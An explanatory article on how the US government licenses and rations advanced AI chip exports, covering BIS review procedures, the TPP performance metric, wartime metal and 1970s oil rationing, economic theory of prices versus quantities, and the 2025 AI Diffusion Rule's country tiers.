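# Government licensing and rationing of AI computing power and chip exports during a shortage

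## What is being rationed and how an export licence works

Governments ration AI computing power when they decide who may have or use advanced AI chips, rather than leaving it entirely to sellers and their prices. They do this through export licences, quotas, priority rules, charges on sales and subsidised access. The United States has required licences for sales of the most powerful chips to China since October 2022, on national security grounds. The chips have also been scarce worldwide since late 2025, so a licence for one buyer increasingly affects how many are left for others.

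The good being rationed is compute, the computing power that companies, universities and governments use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, and a handful of firms supply those chips.

### The chips and the firms behind them

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and training or running it consists mostly of multiplying tables of numbers together. The basic operation is the multiply-accumulate, which means multiplying two numbers and adding a third. A conventional processor does a few of these at a time, while an AI chip contains thousands of small arithmetic units that do them side by side. The most common type of AI chip, the graphics processing unit or GPU, began as a component for video games. Nvidia adapted it by adding circuits for fast 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and, a year later, Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks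 of numbers in one step (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026).

Memory matters almost as much as arithmetic, because the chip has to fetch the model's numbers before it can multiply them. Designers therefore mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled about every 1.4 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double.

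Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the AI chips in use. Its main rivals are AMD, also American, and Google, which develops its own Tensor Processing Units with Broadcom. None of these companies manufactures its own AI chips. TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, fabricates nearly all of them, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply the HBM. The chip designers therefore compete for the same production lines and memory, and an extra chip for one customer can mean one fewer for another (displacement). Buyers have few alternatives outside this supply chain. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate the production capacity of Chinese makers such as Huawei at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2.2% in 2027.

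A supply chain this narrow also makes licensing feasible. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains why regulators target compute rather than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity, governments can shut particular buyers out of the chip market, and officials can count operations but not ideas. Ansari also warns that manufacturing will stay this concentrated only for a limited time.

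### Shortages and ways of sharing out scarce goods

In a shortage, buyers want more than sellers offer at the going price, so something other than price decides who gets the goods.

Suppose a manufacturer can deliver 100 chips at $30,000 each and its customers want 150. It could end the shortage by raising the price until a third of the orders disappear. If the price stays at $30,000, the chips must be allocated another way. The manufacturer can serve customers in the order in which they applied, which is a queue. A government can issue a priority order, which obliges the manufacturer to fill, for example, a defence contractor's order before everybody else's. It can set a quota, which is a maximum for each buyer or country. Or it can require a licence, so that the manufacturer may deliver only after an official has approved the particular sale. A customer who gets a chip for $30,000 and would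 have paid $45,000 gains $15,000. This gain is the scarcity rent, and whoever controls access to the chips can claim some of it.

These methods overlap. Officials can write a quota into a licence, and a licensing office that takes months to review each application creates a queue, even if unintentionally. Unlike the other methods, export licences were not designed for shortages. Governments usually use them to keep a good from a particular buyer, even when supply is plentiful. During a shortage, though, a refusal costs the manufacturer little because another customer will buy the chip, and an approval may leave another buyer waiting.

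### From the control list to a decision

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences. Its Commerce Control List gives each type of sensitive good an entry with a technical description, and the entry for AI chips is 3A090. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published in the Federal Register in October 2023, set the current performance thresholds. A chip is covered if its total processing performance (TPP), a score for arithmetic speed, reaches 4,800. A chip that scores as little as 1,600 is also covered if it packs enough performance into each square millimetre of silicon, which stops designers from escaping the rule by splitting one large chip into several small ones.

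The need for a licence then depends on the destination and on who owns the customer. Until November 2026, the requirement covered exports to about 40 countries and to any company, wherever it operated, with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to the Legal 500 briefing *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. US-headquartered customers in those five countries are exempt, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates among the added countries, with an exception for sales that involve only pre-approved parties.

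These rules cover chips made in Taiwan because the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with certain American technology, software or equipment, under the foreign direct product rule. TSMC uses American tools to make Nvidia's and AMD's American-designed chips, so selling them to a Chinese buyer requires a US licence even if they never enter the United States.

The exporter applies electronically, and BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets the timetable. Within nine days BIS checks the file and either settles it or refers it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite the law and regulation that support it, and one that sends no recommendation in time is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the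 chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President, with five days to file each appeal. The Advisory Committee and the board each vote within 11 days. These steps add up to 90 days, the limit for resolving an application or sending it to the President.

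A licence review can take longer than its time limit because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions or negotiates conditions, while US officials check the recipient abroad, and while governments exchange assurances about how the recipient will use the goods.

BIS can approve an application, deny it or return it without action. An approval covers only the goods, uses and parties in the application. It generally lasts four years, and exporters estimate at the outset how much they will ship in that time. Many never ship the full amount, so the value of approved licences overstates actual exports, as BIS cautioned in its *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023).

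Before a denial, BIS sends the applicant a notice with its reasons and any changes that might alter the outcome. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final on the 45th day, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal. BIS can also return an application without action, neither approving nor denying it, because it has a defect that staff could not resolve or because the sale needs no licence. The exporter may file again, but the new application starts a new 90-day clock. Some exporters never refile, and the return then has the same effect as a denial but is not counted as one in the statistics.

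Licensing has become slower. BIS took 38 days on average in fiscal 2023, when it processed nearly 38,000 applications and approved 85% of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives an average of 62 days for calendar 2025, on about 30,500 applications. The agency regards this as quick because it is well inside the 90-day limit and close to the 2024 average of 60 days, despite a 43-day government shutdown. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited the same figure as evidence of failure in a July 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, along with press reports that BIS was holding some applications indefinitely. On these numbers, most of the slowdown happened before 2025, under the previous administration. The current leadership has not reversed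 it, although it handles about a fifth fewer applications than BIS did in fiscal 2023. Chip companies waited longer than the average exporter, with members of the Semiconductor Industry Association reporting a mean of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for sales to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom.

### How officials lean: review policies and the Entity List

Exporters know beforehand which review policy BIS will apply to each application. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. Under case-by-case review, it judges the application on its facts, with no presumption either way.

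In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on condition that exporters certify, among other things, that American customers will not have to wait longer as a result. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. The change covers only shipments from the United States, so the presumption of denial still applies to an H200 sent to China from a third country.

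Besides the control list, which covers goods, BIS keeps an Entity List of customers. First published in 1997, it now names foreign companies, institutions and individuals that the agency has reasonable cause to believe are acting against US security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to sell them even ordinary goods. The number of Chinese names rose from 218 in 2018 to 787 at the end of 2023. BIS's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* stresses that the list "is not an embargo", since each name has its own review policy. Most face a presumption of denial. Huawei, since 2019, and the chipmaker SMIC, since 2020, have had more complicated policies that include case-by-case review. BIS reviews all licence applications for Sichuan University case by case, and has approved components for tumour treatments at its hospital.

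Between 2018 and 2023 the agencies reviewed 3,934 applications that involved listed Chinese parties. They approved 2,641, worth about $335 billion, and denied, revoked or returned the other 1,293, worth $545 billion. Approvals therefore made up two-thirds of the applications but only 38% of their total value. Neither share is a good measure of how strict the agencies were, because exporters mostly apply when they expect approval, and the approvals for Huawei included exercise equipment and office furniture.

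The list's practical effect depends heavily on who runs it. BIS counts more than 2,100 licences for listed companies under the Biden administration and 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025, and it describes the earlier practice as rubber-stamping. Warren criticises the current leadership for a different kind of leniency. By her account, BIS had added nobody to the list between 9 October 2025 and her letter, and had suspended the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended the restrictions to companies that listed firms partly own. A buyer with a quota knows its share, but one that depends on licences has to guess how officials will use their discretion next year.

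### Counting computing power

BIS defines total processing performance by a short formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because the industry customarily counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, so including their length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. If a chip can work at several lengths, BIS uses the highest score.

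Nvidia's H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore about 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. At 8 bits the H100 is about twice as fast, so its TPP is about the same. Nvidia also advertises a 16-bit speed twice as high, but the chip reaches it only by skipping zeros in the data, and BIS does not count that speedup.

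A per-chip threshold sorts chips by power but doesn't limit how many a buyer may have. To ration chips, officials have to add up the total processing performance (TPP) of all of them. A copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile updated in August 2026 instructs applicants to calculate this total for each item in an order. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power also depends on a total, 12 million TPP.

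That total corresponds to about 760 H100s. Nvidia's newer B300 has 3.54 times the TPP of an H200, as Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate, and the H200 has the same TPP as the H100. Twelve million TPP therefore covers only about 214 B300s. A limit in TPP keeps the permitted computing power fixed as chips improve, whereas a limit of 760 chips would have let a buyer obtain about three and a half times as much by ordering B300s, and more with each faster chip.

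TPP is still a rough unit. It is a theoretical peak that a chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats, and it leaves out memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but it has much more memory, its memory is faster, and it runs large models faster. BIS addressed this in its January 2026 rule by limiting case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

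## Rationing metals and oil, 1941 to 1981

The United States rationed metals during the Second World War and oil during the 1970s. In both periods officials held prices down, so they had to find another way to decide who got the goods. They tried ranking orders, allotting fixed amounts and dividing supplies according to past purchases. Economists have since measured some of the costs and worked out when rationing can do better than a market price.

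### Priority ratings

In 1941 American agencies were placing military orders faster than factories could fill them, so they rated contracts by their importance to the war effort. A rating had a letter from A to C and a number from 1 to 10, and a manufacturer had to complete an A-1 order before an A-2 order. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how quickly the system broke down through what historians call priorities inflation. An official who gave a contract the top rating could not be blamed if it arrived late, and he gave up nothing by doing so. Main contractors could pass ratings on to subcontractors, and they tended to mark every order A-1. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and it later added higher ratings, up to AAA.

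A rating determines which customers a mill serves first, but it doesn't limit the total amount of metal in top-rated orders. If a mill can roll 100 tons a month and has A-1 orders for 150 tons, it can't use the rating to choose among them, so it goes back to first come, first served. Adding a higher grade helps only until most orders carry that grade too.

Ranking can work under other conditions. Wilson (1989), in *Efficient and Competitive Rationing*, found that contracts specifying each customer's place in the order of service can achieve most of the efficiency gains of a spot market, where the price adjusts continually to supply and demand. Suppliers can charge more for a higher place under these contracts, whereas wartime officials did not charge for high ratings. Congress nevertheless kept priority orders available to later governments through the Defense Production Act of 1950.

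President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 to run the mobilisation. The board first tried to repair the system. Under its Production Requirements Plan, manufacturers reported their contracts and stocks, and the board decided how much of each raw material each could buy. The board had too few staff to do this for a long list of materials, and some of its officials opposed the plan.

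### The Controlled Materials Plan

In November 1942 the War Production Board announced a much narrower replacement. The board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) covered carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium, in listed shapes and forms, and the board could add other materials. Ferdinand Eberstadt, a former investment banker, led the work.

The plan started with the claimant agencies, such as the War Department, the Navy and the office that supplied allied countries. There were seven at first and fourteen by the summer of 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). Each agency estimated how much metal its programmes needed. The board compared the total with expected supply and gave each agency a quarterly allotment. The agency had to cut its programmes to fit, then divided the allotment among its main contractors, using numbers that worked as ration tickets. Contractors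 passed these numbers to their subcontractors with their orders, and the mills supplied metal against them and reported shipments to the board. Makers of standard parts, who sold to many customers, applied to the board directly. Cheating was punishable by a fine of $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

Allotments were amounts, so officials could add up the claims and compare the total with supply, which they could not do with ratings. The plan also left most decisions to people with better information. Agencies chose among contractors and contractors chose among suppliers, so the board no longer judged individual factories. Landon-Lane and Rockoff therefore describe the plan as a retreat from detailed planning, although many historians present it as the high point of central control.

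Their figures for the last quarter of 1943 show how the metal moved through the system:

| Metal | Agencies requested | Expected supply | Board allotted | Agencies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

The agencies asked for more than they needed because they expected cuts. The office that distributed aluminium for aircraft overstated its requirements and, for the first two quarters, did not cut planned production when it received less than it had requested. The board allotted more steel than it expected the mills to make, perhaps to keep them working at full capacity.

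The usual argument for the Controlled Materials Plan is that munitions production nearly doubled between 1942 and 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested this argument with monthly data. The plan started partially in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. Output growth had accelerated in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and it slowed from late 1943. Ammunition was the only main category whose growth accelerated between those dates, and it did so in February 1943, before the plan began.

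The metal shortage was also easing by then. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium production in October, and both later fell because orders fell. As the table shows, the agencies did not pass on all the metal they received. Some may have kept a reserve, but few tickets would have gone unused if the metal had been desperately scarce.

This is strong evidence that the plan did not cause the production boom. It is weaker evidence about how well allotments work in a severe shortage, because the plan hardly faced one. The paper accepts that the plan may have helped at the margin. Labour productivity in the Maritime Commission's shipyards rose about 12% between July 1943 and its peak some months later, though the paper attributes most of that to long production runs. The eight-month delay between the announcement and the compulsory start was also a problem, because a manufacturer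 who knew that rationing was coming had a reason to hoard steel. The delay was partly due to the board's difficulty in finding experienced staff.

### Oil price controls and allocation

The oil controls grew out of a general wage and price freeze that President Nixon imposed in August 1971. He lifted many of the other controls after 90 days but kept those on petroleum. Arab producers began an oil embargo in October 1973, and by January 1974 the world price had tripled. Refiners and petrol stations could pass on some of their higher costs, but federal rules limited their margins and kept the price of much domestic crude far below the world price.

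*Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls* (Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer, 2026) argues that a uniform price removes the reason to move fuel to the places that need it most. If petrol is scarcer in Connecticut than in Idaho, a free market price rises in Connecticut and suppliers send more there until the difference disappears. If a price control sets the same price in both states, a supplier earns as much in either, and a one-cent difference in delivery costs is enough to decide where the whole load goes. Some places then get all they want while others get little or nothing.

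This pattern created pressure to control quantities too. Senator Walter Mondale told a congressional committee in 1973 that more than 150 independent stations in Minnesota had closed and that voluntary sharing had failed. The Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act of that year gave each buyer a share based on its 1972 purchases. If total supply fell to 90% of the 1972 level, each buyer would get 90% of what it had bought then. Officials made exceptions for defence, agriculture, essential services and independent refiners, among others.

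Shares based on past purchases are simple to calculate, but they assume that needs have not changed. Rural and holiday areas had plenty of petrol in early 1974, when few tourists were travelling, while cities ran short. The priority list favoured oil production but initially left out the plastics industry, which used propane to make pipes for oil wells. The resulting pipe shortage disrupted oil production.

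The controls also favoured refiners with access to price-controlled domestic crude, who paid much less than those that relied on imports. The entitlements programme, which began in late 1974, was meant to even this out. Suppose controlled crude cost $5 a barrel, imported crude cost $12, and controlled crude made up 40% of the national supply. A refiner needed one entitlement for every controlled barrel it used, and the government issued it entitlements for 40% of its total input. A refiner that used 100 barrels, 60 of them controlled, received 40 entitlements and had to buy another 20 from refiners that used more imports. Each entitlement cost $7, the difference between the two prices, so every refiner's average cost was $9.20 a barrel.

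The arrangement shared the scarcity rent among refiners, but it also subsidised imports during a shortage that an embargo had made worse. In the example, each extra imported barrel earned the refiner 0.4 of an entitlement, worth $2.80, so the refiner paid a net $9.20 for oil that cost the country $12. The Cato Institute's *Why Oil Prices Should Be Decontrolled* used data for May 1979 to estimate that refiners therefore bought about 375 million extra barrels of foreign crude a year. It estimated that this gave oil users $13.2 billion a year in benefits at a cost of $13.7 billion, a net loss of $500 million. The article argued for ending the controls, but even on its figures the demand-side waste was small compared with the sums that changed hands. The estimate assumes that a 1% fall in the price of crude raises its use by 0.5%, and it excludes the effect of low prices on domestic production.

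Queues returned in 1979, after a much smaller drop in supply of about 3.5%. By then price limits differed from company to company. *Market behavior under partial price controls* describes how neighbouring stations charged different prices, with longer queues and poorer service offsetting the lower prices at the cheaper ones. Federal marshals enforced the limits. Reason's *Gas Price Wars* (1979) reported the first arrest, in June, of a Boston station owner selling petrol at $1.52 a gallon. President Reagan ended the remaining controls on oil prices in January 1981.

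### What the controls cost

A price ceiling creates a scarcity rent. If a driver would pay $8 for a tank of petrol that costs $5, the rent is $3. On paper, the ceiling moves that $3 from the oil company to the driver. In practice, drivers compete for the cheap petrol by queueing. A driver who values an hour at $3 and queues for an hour gains nothing, and no one else receives the $3.

Deacon and Sonstelie (1989), in *The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting*, estimated that competition for price-controlled petrol used up 116% of the rent that the controls transferred from suppliers to consumers. The figure can exceed 100% because drivers, besides waiting, bought more on each visit to avoid queuing again, which was sensible for each of them but wasteful overall. On this estimate, motorists as a group would have been better off paying the higher price.

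The result depends on the value of a driver's time, which the same economists had measured in an earlier study. According to Plausibly Exogenous' *Value of Time* (2024), some motorists in the spring of 1980 could either queue for cheap petrol or pay more and avoid the wait. A driver who accepts a half-hour wait to save $2, for example, values an hour at no more than $4. The economists found that drivers valued their time at roughly their after-tax wage.

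Queues also differed from place to place. Frech and Lee (1987), in *The Welfare Cost of Rationing-By-Queuing Across Markets*, estimated the loss from this uneven distribution of petrol in the crises of 1973–74 and 1979. They defined the full price of petrol as the money price plus the cost of waiting. If fuel goes where drivers value it most, the full price is the same everywhere. In California, city drivers waited longer than rural drivers, so moving some petrol to the cities would have reduced the total loss.

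Albrecht and colleagues quantified the misallocation of gasoline in the 1974 shortage. In February the American Automobile Association found that 10.1% of the stations it surveyed had run out of fuel and another 27.6% were limiting purchases. More than 90% of stations in Connecticut and Massachusetts had run out or were limiting purchases, while Idaho, Montana, Utah, Hawaii and Wyoming reported no problems. Nationally, supply was only about 9% below normal.

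Losing 9% of the petrol would have cost consumers about 2% of their usual petrol spending even if the rest had gone where drivers valued it most. The study estimates that sending it to the wrong places cost a further 2.2% to 17.7%, so even the lowest estimate is about as large as the loss from the missing fuel. The range is wide because it depends on how much drivers at empty stations would have paid, which nobody observed. The quantities also had to be inferred, because the survey recorded whether stations were open but not how much they sold. The estimates assume that drivers at open stations bought about 6% more than usual, which implies that the others got about a third less.

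The evidence from natural gas covers a longer period and is easier to interpret, because households cannot resell gas and have no reason to queue for it. Federal price ceilings applied from 1954 to 1989. *The Allocative Cost of Price Ceilings in the U.S. Residential Market* (Davis and Kilian, 2008) estimates how much gas households would have bought if free to choose, based on the choices of households in homes built in the 1990s, after the ceilings had ended. On average, demand exceeded actual sales by 20.3% between 1950 and 2000. Utilities mostly kept supplying existing customers and turned new ones away, so a family in a new house might have to heat it with oil while its neighbour used cheap gas.

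Davis and Kilian (2011) put the cost of gas going to the wrong households at an average of $3.6 billion a year, which nearly tripled earlier estimates of the total loss to American consumers. Because heating systems last for many years, households that had been refused gas continued to bear the cost after the shortage ended. The cost fell most heavily on the Northeast, the Midwest and the South Atlantic states. Senators from the Northeast and Midwest had been the main supporters of the price ceilings.

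The gas price ceilings also covered only gas that crossed state lines, not gas sold within the state that produced it. When the unregulated price rose above the ceilings in the early 1970s, producers kept more of their gas in state. They committed 67% of new reserves to the interstate market in 1964–69 but only 8% in 1970–73. Controlling one part of a market can therefore worsen the shortage there by shifting supply to the uncontrolled part.

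Better data on a recent shortage support the finding that misallocation can harm buyers more than waiting does. Hofmann and Reinmuth (2025), in *Consumer Welfare and Misallocation in Panic Buying of Gasoline*, combined card payments with waiting times from the United Kingdom's two weeks of panic buying in September 2021. Petrol prices barely moved, and drivers who would normally have filled up later crowded out those with emptier tanks. In the worst-hit areas, drivers lost 7.5% of the benefit they would have had under the best possible allocation, mostly because fuel went to the wrong drivers. The loss was 20% to 25% if drivers had been too pessimistic about new deliveries. In that case, limiting sales to drivers with less than half a tank would have restored an efficient allocation. The rule works because a fuel gauge is easy to check and a fairly reliable sign of need.

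### Prices against quantities

Economists had a body of theory about rationing by the time Tobin (1952), in *A Survey of the Theory of Rationing*, reviewed it. The most influential later result comes from Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), which asks how an official should control the output of a good when its costs are uncertain. The official can set a price and let the producer decide how much to make, or order a fixed quantity. With perfect information the two give the same result. Without it, the expected advantage of setting a price is approximately

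Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Δ is the expected gain, in money, from using a price instead of a quantity, so the quantity is better when Δ is negative. σ² is the variance of the marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, around the official's estimate. B″ is the rate at which the benefit of one more unit changes as output grows. It is negative because each extra unit is worth less than the one before. C″ is the rate at which the marginal cost rises with output, and it is positive.

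The formula is a saving minus a cost. Under a fixed price, producers make more when their costs turn out to be low and less when they turn out to be high, which saves σ²/(2C″) on average. But the variation in output costs society σ² × |B″|/(2C″²), since a shortfall hurts more than an equal surplus helps. A fixed price is therefore better when marginal cost rises more steeply than marginal benefit falls, and a fixed quantity is better when it rises less steeply. Uncertainty about the benefits does not appear in the formula because it affects both methods equally.

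Weitzman's example of a good suited to control by fixed quantity is a specialised ball bearing. If a factory runs short, the machines that need the bearings stand idle, and the loss is much larger than the value of the missing parts. If it has too many, the extra ones sit in storage. The benefit of another bearing therefore drops sharply once the factory has enough. Steel and copper in 1943 were similar, because factories had to combine them with other parts to make a ship or an aircraft.

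When many producers have unrelated costs, a single price gains an advantage because it shifts work to whichever producer turns out to be cheapest. When their costs move together, the formula gives the same answer as for a single producer. Nearly all AI chips come from one manufacturer, so a price offers little of this advantage. Weitzman also shows that Δ shrinks towards zero when capacity is fixed, because output will be about the same under a price or a quota. This fits a chip shortage quite well in the short run, when factories are already full. Officials then have little influence over how many chips exist, and the question is who should get them.

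Weitzman's *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective*, a 1974 working paper published in 1977, compares selling a fixed supply at the market-clearing price with giving everybody an equal share. A market directs more of the good to people who need it more, but also to people with more money, whereas equal shares don't depend on need or wealth.

Which effect dominates depends on how much demand varies. Weitzman compares the variance of demand at the market price across the whole population with the variance among people of the same income. If the population variance is more than twice the variance at equal incomes, differences in income drive demand more than differences in need do, and rationing in equal shares serves needs better. Otherwise the market does.

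The test leaves out what happens to the sellers' revenue, which Weitzman warns might be the most important consideration. A government that auctioned a scarce good could give the proceeds to those who went without. The model also holds supply fixed, and Weitzman credits Tobin with the point that the choice can depend on how strongly supply responds to price.

### An example with 100 chips

For example, 100 chips are for sale to three companies. Company A wants 60 and values each at $50,000, B wants 60 at $30,000, and C wants 40 at $10,000.

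In a free market the price settles at $30,000. A buys 60 chips, B buys the other 40, and C buys none. The chips are worth $3 million to A and $1.2 million to B, a total of $4.2 million, and no other division gives a higher one.

If the government caps the price at $10,000 and divides the chips in proportion to current orders (the 1973 oil rules used past purchases), the buyers order 160 chips and each gets 62.5% of its order. A and B get 37.5 chips each and C gets 25. (The fractions are averages over many such sales.) The total value falls to $3.25 million. The seller's revenue falls from $3 million to $1 million, while A and B gain scarcity rents of $1.5 million and $750,000. A and B keep these rents only if they do not spend them competing for a larger share, for example by inflating their orders.

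Allocating chips by price looks much less attractive if A's use of them harms others, as governments fear when the customer might be a foreign military, because the market price doesn't reflect that harm. Suppose each chip A uses causes $25,000 of harm. A's 60 chips then cause $1.5 million of harm, which reduces the value of the market outcome to $2.7 million. The capped price with proportional shares is still worse, at about $2.31 million. The best allocation gives B all 60 chips it wants and A the remaining 40, and is worth $2.8 million.

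At $45,000 per chip, the ranking changes. The market yields $1.5 million and proportional shares yield about $1.56 million. The best allocation gives no chips to A, 60 to B and 40 to C, and is worth $2.2 million.

| Total value after harm | No harm | $25,000 per chip | $45,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | $4.2m | $2.7m | $1.5m |
| $10,000 cap, proportional shares | $3.25m | $2.31m | $1.56m |
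| The same shares, with free resale | $4.2m | $2.7m | $1.5m |
| Best allocation | $4.2m | $2.8m | $2.2m |

Proportional shares beat the market only when the harm exceeds about $42,200 a chip, more than four-fifths of what A would pay. They help only by sending fewer chips to A, and they waste some on C. Rationing that treats buyers alike therefore beats the market only when the harm is large and depends on who the buyer is. Rationing that distinguishes between buyers does much better, and it beats the market even when the harm is $25,000 a chip. A charge on A equal to the harm would also produce the best allocation, but officials would likewise need to know which buyer is A and how much harm it causes.

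The example treats a buyer's bid as a measure of the chips' value. If C were a university with a small budget and an urgent use for the chips, its $10,000 bid would understate its need, and Weitzman's argument for equal shares would apply even without any harm.

Resale changes all of these results. After a proportional division, C can sell its 25 chips to A and B, who bid the price up to $30,000. A ends up with 60 chips, B with 40 and C with none, as in the free market. When there is no harm, resale recovers the whole $950,000 lost under the cap, and C makes a profit of $500,000. Weitzman likewise argues that letting people trade ration tickets leaves both sides better off, although the good may no longer reach those who need it most. At a harm of $25,000, resale still raises the total, from $2.31 million to $2.7 million.

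At $45,000, resale lowers the total slightly, but it lowers it far more when officials have allocated the chips carefully. If officials give every chip to B and C, the total is $2.2 million, and free resale returns 60 of the chips to A and cuts the total to $1.5 million. Williams's *Prices vs Quantities vs Tradable Quantities* reaches a related result for pollution rules, where fixed quotas can beat tradable ones if the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. A chip in A's hands is a poor substitute for a chip in B's when only A's use is harmful. Officials who ration for this reason have to prevent resale, and the incentive to evade them is large. A would pay up to $50,000 for a chip that C bought for $10,000, so A, C and a smuggler could share a gain of as much as $40,000 on each chip.

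## From chip bans to country quotas, 2022 to May 2025

The United States banned sales of the best AI chips to China in 2022, and in 2025 it issued rules limiting how many of them most other countries could buy. The Trump administration abandoned the limits that May, two days before companies had to comply, and negotiated with individual buyers instead.

### A ban above a threshold

The October 2022 controls covered the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. BIS judged that Chinese military and intelligence services would use the chips to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor citizens. It reviewed most license applications under a presumption of denial, so the rule effectively banned exports of chips above a performance threshold and did not restrict those below it.

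Under the first threshold, a chip needed a licence if its arithmetic score reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data rate mattered because developers train large models on thousands of linked chips. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It then slowed the links of the H100 and sold that chip as the H800. Both modified chips did arithmetic as fast as the originals.

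BIS presented its October 2023 rules as closing such loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. It dropped the test for link speed, which brought the A800 and H800 under the ban, and added a test for performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its silicon area. It also created a lower band for weaker chips, those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could send these chips to China if they notified BIS 25 days ahead and officials did not object.

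Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the lower band too. The H20 has the same 814 square millimetres of silicon as the H100, but its TPP is only 2,368, which gives it a density of 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814). Both figures are just under the limits, so Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence until the government began to require one in April 2025.

The threshold therefore limited the performance of each chip but not the number a customer could buy. A customer could match the TPP of one H100 by buying about seven H20s. The H20s need more electricity and wiring for the same work, so they are an imperfect substitute. But the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it better at running trained models than one would expect from its TPP.

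The rules set no limit on quantity outside China either. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that the 2023 rules extended the licence requirement to the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because officials feared that chips would be diverted to China through those regions. A company in Malaysia or India could still order as many H100s as Nvidia would sell it, unless its parent company was Chinese.

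### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had justified the bans by arguing that even a few advanced chips could help a hostile military. In other countries, it worried that a large enough number of chips in one place could train a leading AI model, which somebody could then steal or misuse. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, therefore limited the quantity of chips. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and gave companies until 15 May to comply.

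The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed this requirement for most buyers. It relaxed the requirement more for some countries than for others, and commentators sorted the countries into three tiers.

The first tier was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose countries whose governments had acted against diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served American and allied interests. Companies based there could buy any number of chips without a licence if they certified, among other things, that they would not pass the chips to companies from elsewhere.

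The third tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS continued to presume that it would deny license applications for chip exports to them.

Every other country was in the middle tier, where the quotas applied. This tier included Poland, Israel, India, Switzerland, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen.

### The cap on each middle-tier country

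BIS would presume approval for sales to a middle-tier country until it had licensed chips with a combined TPP of 790 million, and would then refuse further applications. The cap covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Dividing the cap by the TPP of an H100 gives

790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 49,900 H100s

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, puts the price of that many H100s at roughly $1.25 billion. It calculates that the cap would have covered only about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, and describes the cap as shrinking. The permitted computing power would have stayed the same, but the cap would have become tighter relative to the largest American data centres, which were growing every year.

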